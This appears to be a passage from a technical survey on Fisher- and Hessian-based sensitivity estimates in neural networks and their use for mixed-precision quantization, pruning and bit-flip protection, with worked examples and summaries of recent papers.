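An older approach draws labels from the model's probabilities instead of using random signs. *Trade-Offs of Diagonal Fisher Information Matrix Estimators* (Soen and Sun, 2024) compares two such estimators. One averages the squared first derivatives of the drawn label's log-probability, and the other averages its negated second derivatives. Both are correct on average for smooth networks. The paper excludes ReLU from the second-derivative method because ReLU has no second derivative at its corner.

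Their errors depend on different properties of the network. For a given input, the variance of the squared-derivative method grows with the fourth power of the outputs' derivatives with respect to the weight. The variance of the second-derivative method, with N drawn labels, is

cᵀMc / N,

where c lists the second derivatives of the outputs with respect to that weight. In the final layer c is zero, since the logits are linear in its weights, so one drawn label gives the exact answer for that input. One layer earlier, c is proportional to the second derivative of the activation function. With a sigmoid, it vanishes when the unit's input is exactly zero and becomes tiny when the unit saturates. Soen and Sun conclude that the variance differs between groups of weights and is too large to ignore.

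The difference can be large. In the running example at p = 0.99, both units are on and the logits are linear in w₁ and w₂, so the second-derivative method gives the true value, 0.0495, on every draw. The squared-derivative method gives 0.0005 for 99% of draws and 4.90 for the rest, with a standard deviation almost ten times the true value. But second derivatives take much more computation for every weight of a large network. We can also infer little about the error in earlier layers from an error bar measured on the final layer.

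### What traces and diagonals leave out

At p = 0.5, the Fisher matrix of the running example has rows (0.25, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1). Consider two weight changes of the same length:

| δ | δᵀFδ | Using the diagonal only | Using the trace only |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.02, 0.01) | 0 | 0.00020 | 0.00031 |
| (0.01, −0.02) | 0.00063 | 0.00043 | 0.00031 |

The change (0.02, 0.01) moves both logits by the same amount, so it does not affect the prediction. Neither the diagonal nor the trace shows this. As with G, the omission is harmless for independent noise, but it matters when a method changes many weights in a coordinated way.

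One such method, low-rank compression, replaces a weight matrix with the product of two thinner matrices, which changes every weight in a common pattern. Predicting the resulting increase in loss requires the off-diagonal entries of F, but the Fisher matrix for a single 768 × 3,072 layer of the language model BERT has 5.5 trillion entries.

*Scalable Kronecker-Factored Fisher Approximation for Neural Network Parameter Sensitivity* (Chekalina, Moskovskiy and colleagues, 2025; International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) approximates each layer's Fisher matrix as the Kronecker product of two much smaller matrices, A_in and A_out. A_in has an entry for each pair of the layer's inputs, and A_out has an entry for each pair of its outputs. The approximate Fisher entry for two weights is the matching entry of A_in times the matching entry of A_out. For the BERT layer, A_in and A_out together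 have about 10 million entries.

For a dense layer that acts once, the Fisher matrix for a single input is exactly a Kronecker product, so its trace is the product of the factors' traces. This is the product form from the section on activation functions, with M included. Averaging over inputs gives a sum of Kronecker products, which the approximation replaces with a single Kronecker product that usually can't match it exactly.

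To find the best single Kronecker product, the method rearranges the entries of the Fisher matrix so that every Kronecker product becomes a rank-one matrix. It then finds the best rank-one approximation using only repeated matrix-vector multiplications. Multiplying the rearranged matrix by a vector means averaging GᵢᵀZGᵢ over batches, where Gᵢ is the layer's gradient on batch i, arranged in the shape of the weight matrix, and Z is the vector arranged as a square matrix, so the program never builds the full Fisher matrix. One layer took 43 seconds for BERT and 313 seconds for the 13-billion-weight Llama 2.

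To compress a layer, the method multiplies the weight matrix on each side by a square root of the corresponding factor, finds the best low-rank approximation of the result, and then undoes the multiplication. This minimizes the loss increase predicted under the Kronecker approximation, rather than the squared change in the weights.

In small networks trained on artificial data, diagonal and Kronecker-factored compression performed similarly when the inputs were uncorrelated, but the Kronecker version did increasingly better as correlations grew. The gap was large on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. Compressing it by 20% raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 7.2 to 22.6 with the Kronecker factors and to 354 with a diagonal method. Average accuracy on six reasoning tests fell from 63% to 53% with the Kronecker factors and to 35% with the diagonal method.

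These results don't show that the factors accurately approximate the true Fisher matrix. Chekalina and colleagues use the empirical Fisher, which they computed from only 75 batch gradients for the Llama models, and they treat each layer separately. They also report that one Kronecker product leaves out a noticeable share of the matrix in some layers.

Thoma, Groezinger and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Approximation*, found that a closer fit to the empirical Fisher didn't reliably give better compression. They halved the computation in the linear layers of DeiT-B, a vision transformer with 83.3% accuracy on ImageNet before compression. Chekalina and colleagues' method had the closest fit, with a cosine similarity of 0.174 (1 would be a perfect match), but its accuracy was 71.0%. A diagonal method reached 73.0%. An older Kronecker method that treats each image patch as a separate example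 had a similarity of 0.119 but reached 75.9%. Thoma and colleagues' own method, which also leaves out the terms linking different patches, reached 77.5%.

One reason is that the compression inverts the factors, and those from the closest fit were nearly singular, which made the inversion unstable. Thoma and colleagues also argue that the terms linking patches mostly reflect the fixed layout of images and are a poor guide to which parts of a weight matrix to keep. But even the closest fit was poor, so the experiment compares rough approximations and can't show how well an accurate Fisher matrix would work.

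## Using sensitivities to round, prune and protect weights

Some layers of a network tolerate coarse rounding or faulty memory much better than others, so a designer can choose the precision or protection of each layer separately. The designer scores each option by multiplying the layer's trace by the variance of the noise that the option would cause, then picks the combination with the smallest total score that fits the budget for memory, computation or error-correcting code.

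### Choosing bits for two layers

Suppose a network has two layers (the numbers here are invented). Layer A has 1,000 weights and a trace of 900, and layer B has 3,000 weights and a trace of 60. All the weights lie between −1 and 1, so rounding them to b bits gives a step of s = 2/2ᵇ and a rounding-error variance of s²/12 = 1/(3 × 4ᵇ). The budget is 16,000 bits, an average of 4 per weight.

| Bits in A | Bits in B | Squared change from A | Squared change from B | Total |
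|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 75 | 0.02 | 75.02 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.17 | 0.08 | 1.25 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.0003 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

Every row uses the whole budget. Giving A 7 bits and B 3 bits cuts the predicted squared output change by almost three quarters compared with 4 bits everywhere.

Real networks have too many layers to list every combination, so a greedy method gives the next bit to the layer where it lowers the total most per bit of memory. Starting from 3 bits in both layers, a fourth bit for A lowers the total by 3.52 and takes 1,000 bits of memory. A fourth bit for B lowers it by 0.23 and takes 3,000. Memory used on A is 45 times as effective, although A's trace is only 15 times as large, because the sensitivity per weight is 0.9 in A and 0.02 in B.

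Large errors in the trace estimates can leave the choice unchanged. If both estimates are too low by the same factor, the best allocation stays the same. If only B's is too low, 7 and 3 bits are still better than 4 and 4 until B's true trace is about five times the estimate.

### Rounding language models

The first methods of this kind used the Hessian of the loss instead of the output sensitivity. HAWQ (2019) ranked the layers of image classifiers by the largest eigenvalue of their Hessians. HAWQ-V2 (2020) multiplied the average of the Hessian's diagonal, which is the trace divided by the number of weights, by the squared rounding error. The trace suits rounding better than the largest eigenvalue does because rounding noise has no preferred direction.

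Volkova, Ansaripour and colleagues (2026), in *Q-PACE*, apply the same idea while a language model is still training. In quantization-aware training, the model computes with rounded weights so that it can adapt to them. Q-PACE predicts the loss as

loss ≈ unrounded loss + sum over layers of αᵢ × (mean squared rounding error in layer i),

where αᵢ stands for half the trace of that layer's block of the Hessian. This assumes that rounding errors have mean zero, have equal variance within a layer and are uncorrelated between layers.

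To measure αᵢ, the method adds Gaussian noise to layer i alone, runs the model forward, and records the increase in loss. It repeats this at 3 to 10 noise levels and fits a line. To predict the rounding error, it assumes that the error shrinks by a factor of four with each extra bit, which worked slightly better than measuring the error on the actual weights. An exact search then picks a number format for every layer in about a second. Reallocating the formats about ten times was enough for a whole training run, because the sensitivities change much more slowly than the weights.

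The measurement needs no backward pass, but in the middle of training, when the gradient of the loss isn't zero, the gradient term adds error to an estimate from a single draw of noise. This error averages out over many draws, which may be one reason why several noise levels gave better estimates than one.

Volkova and colleagues compared Q-PACE with two baselines. The first, a recipe from NVIDIA, keeps the last layers in high precision. The second, SNIP, solves a similar budget problem but scores layers with gradients and includes errors in the backward pass. The table shows what share of the loss gap between uniform 4-bit and uniform 8-bit training each method closed.

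| Model | Bits per weight | Last layers | SNIP | Q-PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 million weights | 5.0 | 2% | 40% | 55% |
| 500 million weights | 5.5 | 14% | 54% | 80% |
| 800 million weights | 5.5 | 14% | 11% | 26% |
| 4 billion weights | 6.5 | 31% | 32% | 47% |

For the largest model, uniform 4-bit training ended at a loss of 2.278 and uniform 8-bit training at 2.251, a gap of only 0.027. Q-PACE's advantage over either baseline is 0.004, which is probably more than chance, since the standard error over three runs of a smaller model was at most 0.001. The paper also reports a 32-fold gain over the last-layers recipe, but this figure means very little because it comes from dividing by an improvement of about 0.001.

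Across the allocations tried on the 500-million-weight model, the predicted error correlated at 0.98 with the final loss. The correlation was the same when all backward computations ran in 4 bits, so the extra noise didn't make the ranking worse. However, correlation doesn't measure whether the predictions are the right size, since it would still be 0.98 if every predicted increase were three times too small.

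Popular methods for rounding a finished language model don't mention traces at all. AWQ scales up the input channels with large activations before rounding, so that their weights lose less precision. GPTQ rounds a weight matrix one column at a time and adjusts the remaining columns to cancel the error in the layer's output. Xu (2026), in *Activation Sensitivity as a Unifying Principle for Post-Training Quantization*, derives both from a single formula. If the loss gradients at a layer's output have no preferred direction, the sensitivity of input channel j is the average over tokens of

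(activation of channel j)² × (length of the loss gradient at the layer's output)².

This is the product form from the section on activation functions, with a loss gradient in place of the backward factor. AWQ and GPTQ both, in effect, give every token the same gradient length, and AWQ also ignores the correlations between channels that GPTQ keeps. HAWQ-V2's trace is the sum of the sensitivities of all the channels in a layer.

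Including the gradient can reverse a ranking based on squared activations. Suppose one channel has activations of 10 on tokens where the gradient has length 0.01, and another has activations of 1 on tokens where the gradient has length 1. The first channel is 100 times as important as the second by squared activation, but only a hundredth as important by sensitivity.

Xu added the gradient weights to GPTQ and tested the result on simulated layers with 96 inputs and 96 outputs. With 4-bit weights, the excess loss fell to 5% of that from plain rounding, compared with 17% for ordinary GPTQ and 81% for AWQ. The excess loss was about a third of GPTQ's at both 3 and 4 bits, partly because the test favors the new method. Excess loss is computed from the same gradient-weighted matrix that the method uses in its objective, and the simulation makes half the channels active mainly on high-gradient tokens.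 When all simulated tokens had equal gradients, the activation-based and gradient-weighted channel scores were identical. The method also uses gradients of the ordinary training loss, so it has the same problem with confident predictions as the empirical Fisher.

Toftrup, Federici and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Hessian-Guided Framework for Post-Training Quantization*, rounded the weights and activations of Llama 3.2 1B to 4 bits. Layer by layer, they compared several error measures with the divergence between the original and rounded models' predictions. The error in a layer's output correlated only weakly with this divergence, but weighting that error by a Fisher matrix for the layer's outputs gave a clearly stronger correlation. A weighted measure of the errors in the weights alone missed the damage from rounding the activations.

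### Rounding models that control robots

World-action models generate a short video of the future together with a robot's actions, in several denoising steps. An error in the actions may make the robot drop a cup, even when an equal error in the video would do no harm. SteerQuant and Q-WAM therefore measure sensitivity through the Jacobian of the final actions.

Wang and colleagues first tested whether rounding errors of the same relative size affect a robot's final actions equally. They injected such errors into either the video tokens or the action tokens of one block at the last denoising step. In block 14, the video errors disturbed the final actions 2.9 times as much as the action errors did. In block 24, the action errors disturbed them 7.2 times as much as the video errors did, and the robot succeeded in 4 of 9 trials with action errors, compared with 9 of 9 with video errors.

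SteerQuant takes the actual rounding error in a layer's output and estimates how far it would move the final actions. It computes a separate score for each layer, denoising step and type of token, using one backward pass per Rademacher probe for all the scores. The method uses these scores to prioritize errors when it chooses how to scale each layer's channels before rounding. This scaling shifts error from sensitive tokens to insensitive ones. The scores don't allocate bits, since every layer keeps 4-bit weights.

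On 24 simulated household tasks in the RoboCasa benchmark, the unrounded model succeeded 63.3% of the time. With 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, SteerQuant reached 63.2%, 4.59 points above the best baseline. With 4-bit activations it reached 60.1%, a gain of 5.55 points. These gains are about twice the standard deviation between evaluation runs, which was 2 to 2.6 points. The easier LIBERO benchmark left little room for improvement. On one model, SteerQuant scored 98.4%, while QuaRot, which rotates the activations to spread out extreme values and does not measure sensitivity, scored 98.7%.

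Replacing SteerQuant's sensitivity scores with equal ones cut its success from 97% to 18%, although the typical error in the actions rose only from 0.119 to 0.142. SteerQuant therefore depends heavily on its scores, but not all rounding methods do, since QuaRot scored about 98% with the same model on LIBERO. The drop also shows that task success is only loosely related to output error.

Q-WAM, by Akbari and colleagues, keeps the most sensitive directions in high precision. For each layer, it estimates the average of JᵀJ with respect to the layer's inputs and finds the 32 eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. The part of the input along these directions goes through a small 16-bit branch, and the rest goes through a 4-bit branch. The eigenvalues fall by orders of magnitude within a few dozen directions, so the small branch prevents most of the predicted damage.

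To test the prediction, Akbari and colleagues rounded one layer at a time and measured the error in the actions. The first-order score had a correlation of 0.95 with this error, compared with 0.04 for the rounding error at the layer itself.

The main baseline, SVDQuant, also keeps a small 16-bit branch, but chooses it from the largest components of the weight matrix.

| Model | 16 bits | SVDQuant | Q-WAM |
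|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM, simulated | 91.8% | 88.3% | 90.8% |
| ImageWAM, simulated | 93.3% | 84.3% | 93.0% |
| LingBot-VA, simulated | 90.5% | 84.5% | 89.6% |
| Fast-WAM, real robots | 64.8% | 43.2% | 56.0% |
| ImageWAM, real robots | 83.2% | 58.4% | 76.0% |

Each real-robot figure comes from 125 trials. Much of the benefit in simulation came from steps that don't use sensitivities. On ImageWAM, smoothing and rotating the activations raised success from 20.7% to 87.4%, and protecting the sensitive directions added another 5.6 points.

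The traces also supported protecting only the action layers in the two models that have separate groups of layers for images and actions. The action layers hold less than a fifth of the weights but account for 89% of the total trace in one model and 99.99% in the other. Protecting the image layers as well changed average success by only 0.1 and 0.5 points.

### Pruning weights

A local model is much less accurate for pruning than for rounding, because pruning changes weights more. Rounding with a step of 0.05 moves a weight of 0.5 by at most 0.025, while pruning moves it by 0.5. In a smooth network, a change 20 times as large has a second-order error about 400 times as large. Pruning also always moves weights towards zero, so errors in different weights tend to cancel less.

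Removing several weights on one path adds another error. For y = w₁w₂, setting either weight to zero removes the whole output, and the first-order model predicts this exactly. If both weights are set to zero, the model predicts a change of −2y, but the actual change is −y, so the predicted squared change is four times too large. For this reason alone, a sum of separate scores can be badly wrong when a method prunes many layers heavily.

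Yu, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *Hessian-Aware Pruning and Optimal Neural Implant*, score whole channels of an image network. For a channel with n weights, the score is

(trace of the channel's block of the Hessian / 2n) × (sum of its squared weights).

The method removes the channels with the lowest scores. The derivation of these scores assumes that training has reached a minimum. The method estimates the traces with Hutchinson's estimator, which took at most three minutes for ResNet-50 on one graphics processor.

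The score equals the expected increase in loss from random noise with the same length as the vector of removed weights, so it ignores the direction of the change. In the running example, the weights are (1, 0.1) and JᵀJ has trace 7. The corresponding estimate of the squared output change from removing both weights is 7/2 × 1.01 = 3.54. The true value is higher, at 4.82, because the larger weight is also the more sensitive one.

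On ResNet-56 and CIFAR-10, Yu and colleagues compared this score with weight size, random choice and the reverse of their own ranking. At the heaviest pruning level, the results were:

| Ranking | Accuracy | Weights left | Computation left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian score | 92.06% | 22% | 23% |
| Weight size | 91.65% | 38% | 23% |
| Random | 90.18% | 25% | 26% |
| Reversed Hessian score | 88.18% | 23% | 28% |

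At the lightest pruning level, pruning by the Hessian score did only 0.09 points better than pruning by weight size, but it again kept far fewer weights (42% against 62%). The good results of random pruning suggest that retraining repairs much of the damage, so even a poor pruning score can lead to good final accuracy.

As a middle option between keeping and removing a channel, the same paper replaces moderately sensitive 3 × 3 filters with 1 × 1 filters, which have a ninth of the weights, and then retrains the network. This raised ResNet-56's accuracy from 91.6% to 92.9% when between a fifth and a quarter of the computation remained.

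Arpit's pruning score, JBR, is computed from the network's outputs and needs no labels. It uses the earlier prediction of how the outputs change when a group is removed. That prediction keeps the direction of the change and is exact in the running example. Computing it for each input takes one Jacobian-vector product per group and no random probes. Arpit reports that JBR matched or exceeded the best existing pruning methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Older scores therefore sometimes did as well, even though JBR fits the actual change better.

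### Protecting memory that leaks charge

Smaller transistors have thinner insulating layers, and the probability that an electron tunnels through a layer rises exponentially as the layer gets thinner. If enough electrons escape, a stored bit flips. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *Quantum Tunneling-Aware Machine Learning*, work out how these flips change the weights and use the parameter Jacobian to decide which bits to protect with an error-correcting code.

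They store each weight as an 8-bit code that runs from the most negative value to the most positive. Flipping the top bit moves the weight by half the range, flipping the next one moves it by a quarter, and so on. The top bit therefore accounts for three quarters of the variance, and the top two for 94%. If every bit flips independently with probability p, the variance of the change to each weight is about

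(4/3) × p(1 − p) × (largest weight in the layer)² × 4⁻ᵏ,

where k is the number of top bits under protection. At p = 0.10 with no protection, the standard deviation is about 35% of the layer's largest weight. Each protected bit halves it.

Bit flips shrink every weight by a fraction 2p on average, or 20% at p = 0.10. Large positive weights have mostly ones in their top bits, so flips pull them down, while large negative weights have mostly zeros, so flips push them up. Dividing each weight by 1 − 2p before storing it cancels the shrinkage but enlarges the remaining noise. The method therefore tries each layer with and without the correction and keeps the better version. On a network with skip connections, correcting every layer gave accuracy more than 50 points lower than choosing layer by layer.

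With the mean removed, Hwang and Hwang use the first-order formula for independent noise, in which each layer adds its trace times the variance of its weight changes. They measure the sensitivities with the noise procedure, one layer at a time, using 64 unlabelled inputs, ten Gaussian probes per layer and ε = 0.001. The greedy method then allocates protected bits, with at least two for each layer that has a skip connection around it.

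The flip rate p multiplies every layer's noise by the same factor, so it doesn't affect which bits the greedy method protects. This helps explain why the method tolerated wrong guesses about the hardware's flip rate. Across 49 combinations of assumed and actual flip rates, the lowest accuracy was 84%, when the assumed rate was 0.01 and the actual rate was 0.15.

The main test network has 38,160 weights and classifies 8 × 8 pixel images of handwritten digits. Each layer's score below is its sensitivity per weight times the square of its largest weight.

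| Layer | Weights | Score | Protected bits per weight (5% budget) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 144 | 1,094 | 8 |
| Second convolution | 4,608 | 14 | 2 |
| First dense layer | 32,768 | 2 | 0 |
| Output layer | 640 | 388 | 7 |

The budget is the share of all weight bits that are protected. The first dense layer holds 86% of the weights and gets no protection. At p = 0.10, accuracy without protection fell from 98.7% to 18%. The mean correction alone raised it to 31%, bit protection with a 2.5% budget raised it to 89%, and the two together raised it to 93%. Protecting the top bit of every weight required a 12.5% budget and raised accuracy to only 86%.

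Hwang and Hwang then measured the budget needed to reach 95% of the original accuracy on four image networks, compared with protecting the same number of top bits in every layer:

| Network | Weights | Budget with sensitivities | Uniform budget | Reduction | Predicted variance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 151,000 | 0.5% | 16.5% | 33.6 times | 0.13 |
| Small | 38,000 | 2.3% | 21.1% | 9.3 times | 0.18 |
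| With skip connections | 71,000 | 5.0% | 21.5% | 5.0 times | 0.23 |
| Deep | 50,000 | 6.1% | 19.0% | 3.4 times | 0.24 |

The last column predicts the benefit. It gives the ratio of the geometric to the arithmetic mean of the scores, with each layer weighted by its size. If fractions of a bit were possible, the best allocation would multiply the output variance of uniform protection by this ratio, so a smaller number means a larger benefit. For the two layers at the start of this section, the ratio is 0.22, and the best allocation in whole bits reached 0.26.

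The ratio ranks the savings correctly for the four image networks, but not for a small transformer, which had the lowest ratio, 0.08, but also the smallest saving, about threefold. The abstract gives the range as 3.4 to 33.6 times for all five networks. The comparison isn't strict, because the transformer had a different task and a lower flip rate, 0.05. But the ratio compares variances, and the same variance can reduce accuracy by different amounts in different networks.

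Hwang and Hwang also checked the first-order model on the small digit network. For noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.01, the measured sensitivity of each of the four layers varied by no more than 2% as the noise level changed. Real flips at p = 0.10 correspond to a standard deviation of about 0.15, far outside that range. The true output variance was 1.7 times the prediction at p = 0.10 and 2.9 times at p = 0.15, but the ordering of the allocations stayed the same.

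They argue that the allocation method needs only this ordering, because multiplying every prediction by a constant doesn't change the best choice. That is true for a constant, but the factor here grows with the noise, so the prediction error should be larger for an allocation that leaves a sensitive layer unprotected than for one that protects it. The extra error makes bad allocations look better than they are, though not necessarily best. The order was preserved in an experiment on one small network with four layers of weights, but a deep network might behave differently.

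### Ranking layers and predicting the damage

Ranking requires much less accuracy than prediction, and sometimes a much simpler score gives the same ranking. Hwang and Hwang repeated the allocation on the digit network with two other scores. One used only the size of each layer's largest weight, and the other measured the output change directly after adding full-strength flips to one layer at a time. With a 5% budget, both gave exactly the same selection of bits as the Jacobian score, and all three reached 92.9% before any mean correction. Random protection reached 40%. The layers of this network differ so much in importance that any reasonable score ranks the important ones highly.

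On the transformer, weight size did worse:

| Budget | Largest weight | Direct measurement | Jacobian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 37.6% | 61.6% | 61.2% |
| 10% | 77.3% | 85.7% | 88.4% |
| 12.5% | 81.2% | 93.4% | 92.2% |

Weight size failed because the output layer has small weights but every prediction passes through it. The direct measurement did about as well as the Jacobian, better at two budgets and worse at one. It needs a similar number of forward passes and includes the curvature that the first-order model leaves out. But the Jacobian needs only one calibration for every noise level and number of bits, while a direct measurement applies only to the noise used to make it.

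Other comparisons are also mixed. Keeping the last layers in high precision requires no measurement, yet it tied with the gradient-based SNIP on the largest language model. QuaRot slightly outperformed SteerQuant on one benchmark. In Akbari and colleagues' robot model, however, local rounding error was almost unrelated to the damage, which the Jacobian score predicted very accurately. Scores that take little compute seem to fail when the effect of an error depends on what happens to it later in the network, as with tokens processed over many denoising steps or small weights just before the output.

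A correct ranking of allocations isn't enough to decide whether one is safe, because that depends on the size of the damage. In the two-layer example, suppose the squared output change must stay below 0.5. The best allocation has a predicted change of 0.33 and appears to pass. If the true change is 1.7 times the prediction, as in the tunneling experiment, it is 0.56 and the allocation fails, although it is still the best of the four. Running the rounded network on a sample of inputs would reveal this. Only the chosen allocation needs this test, whereas finding the best allocation by testing alone would mean testing every combination of bits.
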